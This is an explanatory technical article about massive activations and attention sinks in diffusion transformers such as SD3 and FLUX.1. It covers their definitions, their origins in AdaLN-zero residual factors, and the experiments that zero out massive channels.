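# Massive activations and attention sinks in diffusion transformers

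## What are massive activations and attention sinks, and what is a diffusion transformer?

A diffusion transformer is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image work this way, and so do most current video generators. Massive activations are a handful of numbers inside such a network that are far larger than the rest. Attention sinks are a few tokens (the pieces into which the network divides its input) that receive much more attention than their content seems to warrant.

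Researchers first found massive activations and attention sinks in language models. The very large values make a network hard to store in low-precision numbers, and the sinks distort the attention maps that people use to see which parts of the input the network relied on.

### Removing noise step by step

Training begins with a real image and deliberately spoils it. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, the paper that introduced the architecture, used the standard recipe:

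noisy image = √a · image + √(1 − a) · noise

The number a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level rises. The network receives the noisy image and the timestep, a number that encodes the noise level, and predicts the noise. Training penalises the squared difference between the predicted and real noise. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise, runs the network, subtracts part of the predicted noise and repeats. Peebles and Xie used 250 such steps for their main measurements.

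Stable Diffusion 3 uses a simpler method, mixing image and noise along a straight line, (1 − t) · image + t · noise, where t = 1 is pure noise. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) trained the network to predict the direction of that line. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) studied the same model but numbered the timesteps in the opposite direction, with 0 at the noisiest step. This makes timestep numbers hard to compare between papers, so "noisy" and "nearly clean" are safer terms.

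Generators commonly use classifier-free guidance to strengthen the prompt's influence on the image. They run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference: prediction without prompt + s · (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt), where s is greater than 1.

The network usually works on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. In Peebles and Xie's setup, a separate autoencoder first compresses a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels to a grid of 32 × 32 cells, with four numbers in each cell. The transformer divides this grid into 256 patches of 2 × 2 cells, and a linear layer turns each patch into a vector. These vectors, with a code for their position added, are the patch tokens. With the same compression and patch size, an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels gives 4,096 patch tokens.

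A token's hidden state is the vector it carries from one block of the network to the next, and each entry of the vector is a channel. The largest of the original models, DiT-XL, has 28 blocks and 1,152 channels. Each block computes an update and adds it to the hidden state, so a huge value that one block writes into a channel stays there until a later block writes the opposite value. After the last block, a linear layer turns every patch token into a prediction for its piece of the image, so the model needs usable information in every patch token, whereas an image classifier can do without some of them.

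### Attention, within the image and between image and text

Each block has an attention part, where tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part, which treats every token on its own. In the attention part, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The network compares token i's query with token j's key by a dot product, which gives a score for every pair. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors, and applies the softmax function to each row: it exponentiates every score and divides by the row's total. In matrix form:

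A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = A · V

Row i of A holds the weights token i uses to combine the values of all the tokens. The weights are positive and sum to one, so a token whose query matches no key in particular must still distribute a total weight of one. A block runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

Column j of A contains the attention that token j receives from each query. Wu and Summa define the incoming attention mass of token j as the average of this column over all N queries, (1/N) · Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ. Since every row of A sums to one, the masses of all tokens also sum to one, and the average mass is 1/N.

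The original diffusion transformer was conditioned only on class labels such as "golden retriever". Some early text-to-image versions added the prompt through cross-attention, in which image tokens attend to a text representation that stays fixed. Esser and colleagues replaced this with joint attention, in a design called MM-DiT. Text and image tokens keep separate weight matrices, but the network concatenates their queries, keys and values into one sequence and performs a single attention operation over it, so the text and image tokens update each other. According to *TIDE* (2026), a paper on text-to-image generation, most leading models now use this design.

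In joint attention, an image token's attention weights sum to one across text and image tokens together, so any weight it puts on a text token leaves less for the other image patches. A sink can be either a text token or an image token. No mask hides any part of the sequence, so every token can attend to every other, unlike in the language models where this research began.

### AdaLN-zero

The same network has to work on almost pure noise and on an almost finished image, so it needs the noise level as an input. Peebles and Xie compared four ways of supplying it, and adaptive layer normalisation with a zero start, or AdaLN-zero, worked best. After 400,000 training steps, its FID, a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, was nearly half that of a model that received the same information as extra tokens. It also needed less computation than cross-attention, another of the four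 methods.

Ordinary layer normalisation takes a token's vector, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. AdaLN-zero adds a small network that reads the timestep and the condition (a class label, or in Stable Diffusion 3 a summary vector of the prompt) and puts out three numbers for every channel: a scale γ, a shift β and a residual factor α. The block then works as follows, with all products taken channel by channel:

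modulated input: ẑ = (1 + γ) · LayerNorm(z) + β

residual update: z + α · Block(ẑ)

Papers often shorten the second line to z + α · Block(z) and count the normalisation as part of the block. The full procedure runs twice per block, once around attention and once around the feed-forward part, so each block uses six vectors. *Image Editing Models are Numerical Solvers* (2026) writes out both halves. The "zero" refers to the start of training, when every α is zero and each block passes its input on unchanged. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls this initialisation important for stable training.

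α multiplies the block's output and does not change the carried state. Two equations in *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) apply α to the carried state instead, but they contradict another equation in the paper and the original design. All the patches of an image share γ, β and α, because these depend only on the timestep and the condition. A large α in some channel therefore enlarges the update to that channel in every patch.

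### Massive channel, high-norm token, attention sink

People often run these three together, partly because in language models they tend to show up at the same place.

A massive activation is an unusually large value in one channel at one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, where they required a magnitude above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. Gan, Tu and colleagues relaxed this to about 100 times the median when they applied the idea to diffusion transformers. The largest values they list for two well-known generators average 40 to 45 in magnitude, against medians of 0.13 and 0.21, and would meet neither of the original criteria.

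A massive channel is one in which massive activations occur. A high-norm token is one whose whole vector is much longer than those of other tokens. An attention sink is a token with a very large incoming attention mass, which you find by looking at the attention matrix rather than the hidden states. The invented example below has four tokens and four channels. The left half shows the hidden states, and the right half shows how each token divides its attention.

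| Token | Ch. 1 | Ch. 2 | Ch. 3 | Ch. 4 | Length | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 60 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| B | −0.5 | 61 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 61 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.7 | 59 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 59 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| D | −0.3 | 240 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 240 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Incoming mass | | | | | | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

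The median magnitude is 0.5, so anything above about 50 counts as massive by the looser rule. Channel 2 is the massive channel, and it is massive at every token. Token D is the high-norm token, with a norm four times that of its neighbours. Token B is the attention sink because it receives 70% of the attention, compared with 25% under an even split. Token B has an ordinary norm, and token D receives the least attention of the four.

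Normalisation explains that last point. Attention works on normalised vectors, and layer normalisation turns A and D into nearly the same vector, about −0.6 in three channels and 1.7 in channel 2. This removes the extra length before attention compares queries with keys. A high-norm token also doesn't need a massive channel. If all 1,152 of a token's channels were ten times the usual size, its vector would be ten times as long as the others, but none of its values would be near the 100-fold threshold.

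Definitions of a sink differ too. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a sink as a token that carries little information and whose total incoming attention exceeds the average by some large factor, for instance 1,000. Wu and Summa take the k tokens with the greatest incoming mass, separately for each head and each denoising step. Under their rule, every head has a sink, even one that spreads its attention almost evenly. But no token can meet a threshold of 1,000 in a sequence of fewer than 1,000 tokens, because the average total is exactly 1 and a token can receive at most one unit from each query. Two papers can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a model has sinks from the same attention weights.

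### What came before: language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can attend only to itself and to earlier ones. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted to run such models on endless text by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory, but this failed. With Llama-2-13B and a memory of 1,024 recent tokens, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens of the text plus the latest 1,020, it dropped to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60.

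So the position of the first tokens mattered much more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues argued that this happens because softmax makes each token's attention weights sum to one, so weight that has no useful destination must still go somewhere, and the opening tokens are convenient because all later tokens can see them. In diffusion transformers, the attention weights also sum to one, but all positions are equally visible, so only the first part of this explanation applies.

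Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B, a model from the same family. The activations appeared in two fixed channels, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. A short text had at most four of them among some 40,000 values, and the largest was about 10,000 times the median. Setting these four values to zero at one layer reduced average accuracy on five question sets from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their averages over 100 other texts left it at 68.94%. The values therefore act as constants, called biases in neural networks, and carry no information about the particular text. Attention also gathered on the tokens that held these values, and those tokens contributed almost the same output to every token that attended to them. When Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model with an explicit learnable bias in each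 attention head, it never developed massive activations.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the link between massive activations and attention sinks to the usual design of language models, in which a block normalises its input but adds its output to the unnormalised hidden state. One or two early blocks write enormous values into a few channels of a few tokens. Normalisation turns those tokens into nearly constant vectors, whatever the text, and attention heads can use a constant vector as a sink. Arranging the normalisation differently can remove the massive activations while leaving the sinks, without harming language modelling.

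This result and the collapse reported in 2024 come from different experiments, so they need not conflict. Zeroing a value in a trained network removes something the network has come to depend on, while a network trained with a different design may never come to depend on it. Therefore, when deleting something from a trained image generator causes damage, that doesn't show that a generator trained differently would need it.

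Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single channel at the input of one feed-forward network controls whether the spike appears. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, studied whole vectors instead of single values. They found that the vectors of all high-norm tokens in LLaMA2-7B point in nearly the same direction, with an average angle of 3.1 degrees between any two. The length of these vectors rises sharply within one layer, whereas in the vision model DINOv2 it grows gradually.

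### What came before: vision transformers

A vision transformer reads an image as a sequence of patches to classify or describe it. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced bright specks in the attention maps of several such models to tokens with a high norm, or vector length. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of the training, and occurred at patches that closely resembled their neighbours, typically plain background.

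To see what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on them. These models recovered a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were more useful for identifying the content of the whole image. On a test of aircraft types, one randomly chosen ordinary token gave 17.1% accuracy, while one high-norm token gave 79.1%. The researchers concluded that the network reuses expendable patches to store global information. To provide separate storage, they added a few learnable tokens, called registers, to the input sequence and discarded them at the output. This eliminated the high-norm patches. Classification accuracy barely changed, but a method that finds objects from DINOv2's features improved from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark. The same method got slightly worse with another model, OpenCLIP.

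Other evidence suggests that registers act as biases, at least for classification, rather than storing information about the image. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the contents of all the registers with averages over 10,000 images, which removes anything specific to the current image, and accuracy stayed within about 0.2 points. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations had moved into one particular register, which also received most of the attention from the token that summarises the image. Su and colleagues reasonably conclude that registers move an attention sink rather than remove it.

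Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the work on more models. For the largest DINOv2 they confirmed nearly everything: high-norm tokens on redundant patches, little local information, more global information (68.3% against 50.0% in image classification), and clean maps with registers. Elsewhere the picture broke up:

- A bright spot in an attention map need not be a high-norm token. In DINOv2-L some patches drew heavy attention while their length stayed normal.
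- Size is not the deciding factor. The small OpenCLIP-B had as many high-norm tokens as its larger sibling or more, whereas the small and base versions of DINOv2 had none to speak of.
- Hierarchical models, which merge patches or limit attention to windows, divide the labour differently. In PVT-b2 the high-norm tokens gave away their position every single time, and in Swin-S they were better than ordinary tokens at reconstructing pixels.

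The comparison is weakened because Baxevanakis and colleagues labelled the longest 2% of tokens as outliers in every model, even where the lengths show no separate group of outliers. Their first point, that the gap between B and D in the invented table exists in real networks, does not depend on this labelling and is the important one here.

Sun, Chen and colleagues also found a vision transformer that fitted neither pattern. In MAE, a model trained to fill in missing patches, one channel was uniformly large at all tokens, and they declined to call this a massive activation. Gan, Tu and colleagues later used that term for the same pattern in diffusion transformers, where a few fixed channels are massive at every image patch. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, suggest that the pattern suits a network that has to reconstruct local content everywhere. MAE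 is consistent with this explanation because it has a similar job, but one model is weak evidence. Findings about a few special tokens in language models do not automatically apply to channels that are large at every patch.

### The measures

Studies of image generators judge the effect of an intervention with a small set of automatic scores.

- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones, using features from an image classifier; lower is better.
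- CLIP-T scores how well an image matches its prompt, as the similarity between the two in CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions.
- ImageReward is a model trained on human ratings that estimates how much people would like an image for a given prompt.
- HPS-v2 does the same job with a different model and a different collection of human choices.
- GenEval is a set of 553 short prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions, with an object detector to check the results; some studies borrow the prompts and score the images in other ways.
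- DPG-Bench uses about a thousand long, detailed prompts, and a question-answering model checks the details one by one.
- LPIPS measures how different two images look, based on the features of a neural network. A high value between a normal image and an altered one means that the picture changed, which may or may not mean that it got worse.

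## Which channels become massive, and what produces them?

### First sightings in low-precision work

Engineers encountered the oversized channels while using quantization to make diffusion transformers more efficient. Quantization rounds a network's numbers to a small set of evenly spaced levels, 256 of them with eight bits. If all the values lie between −5 and 5, neighbouring levels are about 0.04 apart. Extending the scale to include a single value of 245 widens the gap to about 1, so most of the ordinary values round to a few levels.

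Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PTQ4DiT*, examined the inputs to linear layers inside the blocks of the original class-conditional diffusion transformer. They scored each channel by its largest absolute value over all tokens, and called the few that scored far above the rest salient channels. The scores also changed a lot from one denoising step to the next, so rounding levels that suited one step could be wrong for another. The weight matrices also had salient channels, but different ones.

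These measurements did not yet identify massive activations as later papers define them. A maximum over tokens is the same whether a channel is huge at one token or at all of them. The input to a linear layer also differs from the hidden state passed between blocks, because the block has already normalised or otherwise transformed that state.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LRQ-DiT*, measured the input to one late attention layer of PixArt, an early text-to-image diffusion transformer. They found that 3.6% of the values exceeded 10, 0.1% exceeded 100, and the largest was 245. The largest values sat in a few channels, occurred across all tokens and did not depend on the prompt. PixArt-α has 1,152 channels, so a single channel above 100 at every token would make up 0.09% of the values, close to the measured 0.1%.

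### Where the massive channels are

In May 2025, Gan and colleagues had already reported the same pattern in the hidden state itself. They applied their 100-times-median rule to the hidden states of all patches at one point in the network and found one massive channel in Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5), number 676, and two in FLUX.1, numbers 154 and 1446. These channels were massive at every image patch, whatever the image, whereas the outliers in language models and most vision transformers appear at a few tokens.

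Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older image generator built on a convolutional network called a U-Net, had no massive activations. This suggests that something in the transformer design produces them, but the two kinds of model differ in much more than AdaLN-zero, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

In *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) identified channel 810 as massive in Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). One line of their appendix gives 293, but the main text and the table of settings both give 810. In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found one dominant channel in each of four video generators.

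| Model | Output | Channels per token | Massive channel | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3 | image | 1,536 | 810 | about 150 |
| SD3.5 | image | 2,432 | 676 | mean −44.5 |
| FLUX.1 | image | 3,072 | 154 and 1446 | means 40.7 and −31.6, listed by size |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | video | 1,536 | 1188 | peak 45.4 |
| Wan2.2-5B | video | 3,072 | 1938 | peak 63.3 |
| CogVideoX-5B | video | 3,072 | 1982 | peak 412.5 |
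| LTX-2 | video | 4,096 | 3999 | peak 321.0 |

Channel numbers are arbitrary, because shuffling a network's channels and rearranging its weights to match would give exactly the same images. Within one trained model, however, the massive channel stays the same from image to image. SD3 and SD3.5 have different massive channels, even though they come from the same family.

The sizes are only roughly comparable, because the groups measured at different layers and noise levels and used different rules. Cheng and colleagues found each channel's peak magnitude over all tokens and called a channel massive if its peak exceeded 50 times the average peak across channels. Wan2.1's channel 1188 reached 58 times that average, and LTX-2's channel 3999 reached 110 times. Their threshold of 50 isn't simply half as strict as Gan and colleagues' 100, because an average of peaks is normally larger than a median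 of single values.

Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, dropped the threshold. They ranked channels by the absolute value of their mean over tokens and called the top k massive. They repeated this for each image and layer, treating text and image tokens separately. Under this rule, every layer of every model has massive channels. In several experiments they used k = 12. For FLUX.1 that would mean the two channels that pass the 100-times test plus ten that don't, so a result about "massive activations" in their sense may be about moderately large channels.

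Gan and colleagues returned to a threshold in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026). They compute a channel's mean magnitude aᵢ over a small set of sample images, all timesteps and all patches, and select the channel if

aᵢ > τ · median(a)

where τ is a chosen ratio. They do this once per block and then keep the selection for all prompts. The order of averaging matters. A channel that is +50 at half the patches and −50 at the other half has a mean of zero, so it would rank at the bottom for Turri and colleagues, while its mean magnitude of 50 would put it near the top here.

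### Does a massive channel carry information about the picture?

In their May 2025 paper, Gan and colleagues ranked the channels by average magnitude and listed the mean and spread of some channels across an image's patches.

| Channel, by rank | SD3.5 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −44.51 ± 0.50 | 40.66 ± 3.99 |
| 2nd | 2.03 ± 1.39 | −31.62 ± 8.50 |
| 10th | −0.18 ± 2.36 | −0.41 ± 3.16 |
| 20th | −0.25 ± 2.07 | 0.49 ± 2.92 |
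| Median magnitude | 0.21 | 0.13 |

SD3.5's top channel is about 210 times the median, while the second-highest channel is only about 10 times the median. The 10th and 20th channels have means near zero because they are positive at some patches and negative at others.

A channel can carry information about a particular patch only if its value differs between patches. In SD3.5, the top channel's value is close to −44.5 everywhere, with a spread of about 1% of the mean. Gan and colleagues concluded that massive activations hold little local information. They also pointed out that when every patch vector has the same enormous entry, all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, which makes it harder to compare patches by the angle between them.

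The numbers support this conclusion fairly well for SD3.5 but not for FLUX.1, where the two massive channels have spreads of 3.99 and 8.50, larger than those of the ordinary channels in the table. These spreads look small only next to the very large means, and a later linear layer can cancel a constant mean with its bias term while keeping the variation. The important question is therefore whether the variation follows the content of the image.

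Two papers from 2026 indicate that the massive channels carry information about the image. In *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, Gan and colleagues plotted these channels as maps over the image, found structured patterns, and argued against simply discarding the channels, which qualifies their own earlier claim. Turri and colleagues sorted the image patches in FLUX.2-klein into two groups using only the top 12 channels, then compared the result with a foreground mask that a separate segmentation model drew on the finished image. Over 1,600 prompts, the average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) peaked at about 0.5, in layer 10. The 12 lowest-ranked channels gave about 0.2, and random channels fell in between. An overlap of 0.5 is only a rough outline of the subject, and some of the 12 channels may be well short of massive by the 100-times rule, but the result is still hard to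 reconcile with the view that the large channels carry no information.

In video models, massive activations also vary with a token's position. A video autoencoder compresses the first frame on its own and later frames in groups, usually of four, and it pads the edges of each frame with zeros. The first compressed frame and the edges therefore carry less content. Cheng and colleagues found the largest massive activations in these places. In Wan2.1, they were about 19% larger in the first compressed frame than in a typical later one. Early in denoising, they were also about 10% larger at frame edges than inside the frame, and this difference fell to 2% by the end.

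Cheng and colleagues then tested what sets the pattern by changing only the codes Wan2.1 gives each token for its row, column and time. When they shifted the row numbers by 15 in a grid of 30 rows, the peaks moved from the top and bottom edges to the middle of the frame. When they gave the first two or four compressed frames the same time code, the raised values spread over all of those frames. So the model has learned to make the massive channel larger at certain coordinates, even when the tokens there come from the middle of the picture. This is the clearest experiment on the cause of any feature of massive activations in diffusion transformers, but it explains only how the size varies from token to token, not why the network uses channel 1188.

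### The residual-factor account

The leading explanation for why particular channels become massive is based on the residual factor α in the block's update rule, z + α · Block(z). After many blocks, a channel's value is its starting value plus the sum of all the updates. All patches share α, so a large α in channel 810 magnifies the updates to that channel at every patch. This would explain why the same channel is always massive and why it is massive at every patch.

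In May 2025, Gan and colleagues plotted the size of the hidden state and the size of α for each channel, and found that the peaks fell in the same channels in all the diffusion transformers they examined. They hypothesized that α causes the peaks in the hidden state. By October, Gan and colleagues had found the same match in SD3, where both peaks are at channel 810, and wrote that α "governs" the pattern, a stronger claim based on the same kind of evidence.

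The argument also doesn't explain why the massive channel is nearly constant across patches. Multiplying by α enlarges a channel's mean and spread by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. In SD3.5 the spread of the massive channel is about a ninetieth of its mean, while the spread of the 10th channel is thirteen times its mean. No value of α could turn an update that looks like the second into one that looks like the first. If a block's output in some channel runs from −1 to 1 across the patches, an α of 40 makes it run from −40 to 40. For the total to be near −44.5 at every patch, the blocks must output nearly the same number at every patch before α magnifies it. Training could also have produced the magnification elsewhere, by enlarging the weights of the block's last linear layer for that channel. A peak in α therefore shows where some of the amplification happens, but not why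 the network produces a large constant in that channel.

### Noise level, prompt and training

If α drives the massive activations, then changing one of its two inputs, the timestep or the prompt, should change them. Gan and colleagues found that the massive value in SD3 stayed at around 150 across 1,000 prompts. The timestep had a strong effect. As the image went from noisy to nearly clean, the value grew steadily in SD3, SD3.5 and FLUX.1. In DiT-XL, the class-conditional model, it grew only during the second half of denoising.

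The result on prompts rules out only the wording of the prompt as the source of the large value, whether the prompt enters through AdaLN-zero or through attention. PixArt-α is consistent with this, since it has massive activations even though its AdaLN layers take only the timestep as input. These findings are compatible with the outlines that Turri and colleagues found, because a channel can have the same average size for every prompt and still be slightly higher on the dog than on the grass.

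The result on noise level is harder to interpret because the timestep and the image change together during normal generation. The massive value might grow because α changes or because the patches feeding the blocks get cleaner. The timestep also sets the scale γ and the shift β, which change what each block computes before α multiplies it. Feeding the network a noisy image with the timestep of a nearly clean one would help separate these possibilities. In the May 2025 paper, Gan and colleagues used γ and β to clean up FLUX.1's features for matching points between images. Values computed from the timestep alone raised accuracy from 29.9% to 60.9%, while values computed from the text alone lowered it to 20.3%. This suggests that the timestep code itself carries the relevant information, but it concerns γ and β and isn't direct evidence about α.

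Gan and colleagues saw massive activations in DiT-XL before 50,000 training iterations, and they found them in every layer and at every model size. Training must create them, because every α starts at zero. Gan and colleagues took the early appearance as a sign that the network needs them, but a by-product that this design produces quickly would also appear early. Their presence in every layer is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a single early block could have written the value that all the later layers carry.

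### What has been tested

*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (July 2026) extends the evidence to more models but does little to show that α causes massive channels, because it doesn't change α and observe the effect. Gan and colleagues repeat the comparison between α and the hidden state and again find that the peaks line up. They also select massive channels in FLUX.2, the Wan video models, PixArt-α, whose blocks share their AdaLN layers, and SANA, which uses linear attention instead of softmax attention. If SANA's channels are of the same kind, massive channels don't require softmax attention.

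Training a diffusion transformer with a single α per block, shared by all its channels, would test whether massive channels need a per-channel α. If they still formed, the per-channel α would be merely a convenient place for a magnification that the network learns either way. Changing α in a finished model would tell us little, because α multiplies the update, so lowering it in channel 810 would almost automatically shrink the value there.

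Language models have massive activations but no AdaLN-zero, so AdaLN-zero can't be the general cause. At most, it explains the form they take in image generators. Retraining experiments on language models have had mixed results. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) compared several ways of carrying the hidden state from layer to layer. With the standard design, massive activations emerged after the seventh layer, but two of the alternatives showed no significant ones. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested the idea that massive activations serve as a stable place in a hidden state that the network must constantly overwrite. The experiment gave the model a separate stable channel, which should have made them unnecessary, but they still appeared, smaller and more concentrated on the first token.

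How a network adds up its updates can determine whether massive activations form, but giving the network what they seem to provide doesn't reliably remove them. In diffusion transformers, α is a good guide to which channels are massive, but it is still a hypothesis that α makes them massive. The near-constant output of the blocks in those channels needs a separate explanation.

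## What happens to the image when massive channels are disturbed?

Two groups set massive channels to zero while a trained model was generating an image. Gan and colleagues found that fine detail suffered while objects and layout survived, and concluded that the channels drive local detail. Turri and colleagues found that the match with the prompt collapsed as well, and concluded that the channels carry the meaning of the picture. But the two groups removed very different amounts, and zero is an unusual value for a channel that is normally near 90.

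### Removing one channel in one block

Gan and colleagues ran SD3 up to block 6 of 24, set channel 810 to zero at every image patch, and then ran the remaining blocks. The subject, colours and composition stayed close to those of the normal image, but textures and small parts such as eyes and hair got visibly worse.

They then used four automatic scores to compare images from the normal and altered models. The table gives the share of comparisons that the altered model won, so 50% means no consistent difference.

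| Score | What it estimates | Wins for the altered model |
|---|---|---|
| BLIPScore | match with the prompt | 46.2% |
| CLIPScore | match with the prompt | 51.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | human preference | 2.8% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | visual appeal | 7.8% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the prompt's content survives. The other two are weaker evidence about detail, because neither score isolates it. An image with dull colours or a slight haze would also lose on human preference. A win rate doesn't measure how much worse an image is, so a small but consistent loss could also produce 2.8%. The claim about detail therefore depends mostly on the sample images.

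Gan and colleagues ran two controls. Zeroing one randomly chosen ordinary channel had almost no effect, but this is a weak test. The median value in the hidden state is about 0.6, so removing a typical channel changes the hidden state about 150 times less than removing channel 810. For a stricter control, they zeroed about 50 random channels, enough to match the total absolute change from removing channel 810. These images kept their detail but had noise spread evenly across them. Since removing channel 810 reduced detail without adding noise, Gan and colleagues argued that the channel has a specific role.

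This second control matches the total amount of change but not the distance the hidden state moves. One change of 90 moves it by 90, while fifty changes of 1.8 move it by only about 13 (1.8 × √50). Layer normalisation depends on squared values, so the single large change affects it much more.

In another experiment, Gan and colleagues used Detail Guidance, a sampling method that steers the image away from what the model with its massive channel zeroed would produce. When they zeroed the channel only at the patches showing a dog, the dog gained detail while a cat and the background stayed almost the same. So the effect of the channel at a patch is mostly local. But ordinary channels might also have mostly local effects, since each patch token produces its own piece of the image, and the experiment didn't zero ordinary channels at selected patches for comparison.

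They also argued from timing, since diffusion models settle the composition while the image is noisy and add detail later, and the massive value in SD3 grows as the image gets cleaner. But that growth was measured at block 12. At block 6, where they zeroed the channel, its mean was 87.4 at a noisy step, 89.5 halfway and 86.4 near the end, so it was about as large while the model was settling the composition.

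In their July 2026 follow-up, Gan and colleagues leave the massive channels almost intact at noisy steps and shrink them towards zero only later. Their stated reason is that the early values help form the image's global structure. This is hard to reconcile with the simpler claim that massive channels matter only for detail.

### Removing the top channels everywhere

Turri and colleagues zeroed the top k channels at every layer and denoising step in FLUX.1-schnell, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-klein, Qwen-Image and SANA1.5, with five images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They gradually increased k and recorded CLIP-T, ImageReward, a predicted aesthetic score and FID as percentages of the normal model's results.

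Images from all five models deteriorated sharply when the massive channels were disturbed, while zeroing the k lowest-ranked channels had only a limited effect. A second run on GenAI-Bench, a set of more complex prompts, showed the same pattern. Because the ranking uses each channel's mean, some of the lowest-ranked channels may vary considerably from patch to patch.

The experiment builds on work by Pham, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers*. They removed up to two-thirds of the entries, smallest first, from the vector that specifies which class a diffusion transformer draws, with little loss of quality. That vector feeds the AdaLN layers and isn't the hidden state, but the small entries are largely dispensable in both.

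In the models with separate text and image streams, Turri and colleagues also disturbed each stream on its own. Zeroing the top channels of the text tokens reduced CLIP-T and ImageReward by amounts similar to zeroing those of the image tokens. Zeroing the image-token channels worsened FID and the aesthetic score more, and produced more unnatural artefacts. When the text tokens were disturbed, the models could still make plausible images, but these matched their prompts less well.

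You would expect this difference even if massive channels had the same function in both streams, because the final layer turns image tokens directly into pieces of the picture, while text tokens affect the picture only through attention.

### Do the two results conflict?

Using CLIP to measure how well the image matched the prompt, Gan and colleagues found no consistent change, while Turri and colleagues found a sharp drop. The difference in the number of channel removals is large enough to explain this. In SD3, Gan and colleagues zeroed one channel at one block in each of 28 denoising steps, or 28 removals per image. Turri and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev, which has 57 blocks and also ran for 28 steps. With k = 12, their method makes 12 × 57 × 28 = 19,152 removals per image in each stream it disturbs, nearly 700 times as many.

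Later blocks may also restore a channel that is zeroed at only one block. In SD3, channel 810 averages about 90 at block 6 and about 150 at block 12, so the blocks in between add roughly 60. If they still added that much after the channel was zeroed, it would be massive again halfway through the network. Zeroing the channel at every layer prevents this.

The looser definition also contributes to the difference, because in FLUX.1 a collapse at any k above two may come partly from channels that fail the 100-times test.

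Heavy damage also makes the prompt scores hard to interpret. An image that consists mostly of artefacts will have a low CLIP-T score for "golden retriever", whatever the zeroed channels were doing. A lower score therefore shows that the model can no longer draw the retriever, but not that those channels carried the word "retriever".

The two sets of results are compatible, and the disagreement is about how to interpret them. A small disturbance might damage fine detail, and a larger one the whole image. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, because the groups used different models. A suitable test would set one, two or twelve channels to zero in the same model, at one block or at every block, and score the images with the same metrics each time.

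### What zeroing does to the rest of the network

Even if the size of the disturbance were well chosen, the method would still have a problem, because removing a huge value also changes every other channel at the next layer normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation, and channel 810 accounts for a large part of it.

Suppose the other 1,535 channels in SD3 have a standard deviation of 1. With channel 810 at 89.5, the standard deviation of the whole token is

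√(1 + 89.5² / 1,536) ≈ 2.5

When channel 810 is set to zero, the standard deviation falls back to about 1. After normalisation, all the other channels are then 2.5 times as large as the next block normally receives. If the other channels have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, they become about 1.5 times as large. In both cases, everything in the hidden state is distorted, and the image could lose detail for that reason alone. The control with 50 random channels doesn't reproduce this effect, because removing about 3% of the ordinary channels hardly changes the overall standard deviation.

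Replacing the channel's values with their mean would be better than zeroing them, because it removes the variation across patches and images but keeps the normalisation close to its usual scale. When Sun and colleagues did this in a language model, accuracy held steady, whereas zeroing nearly halved it.

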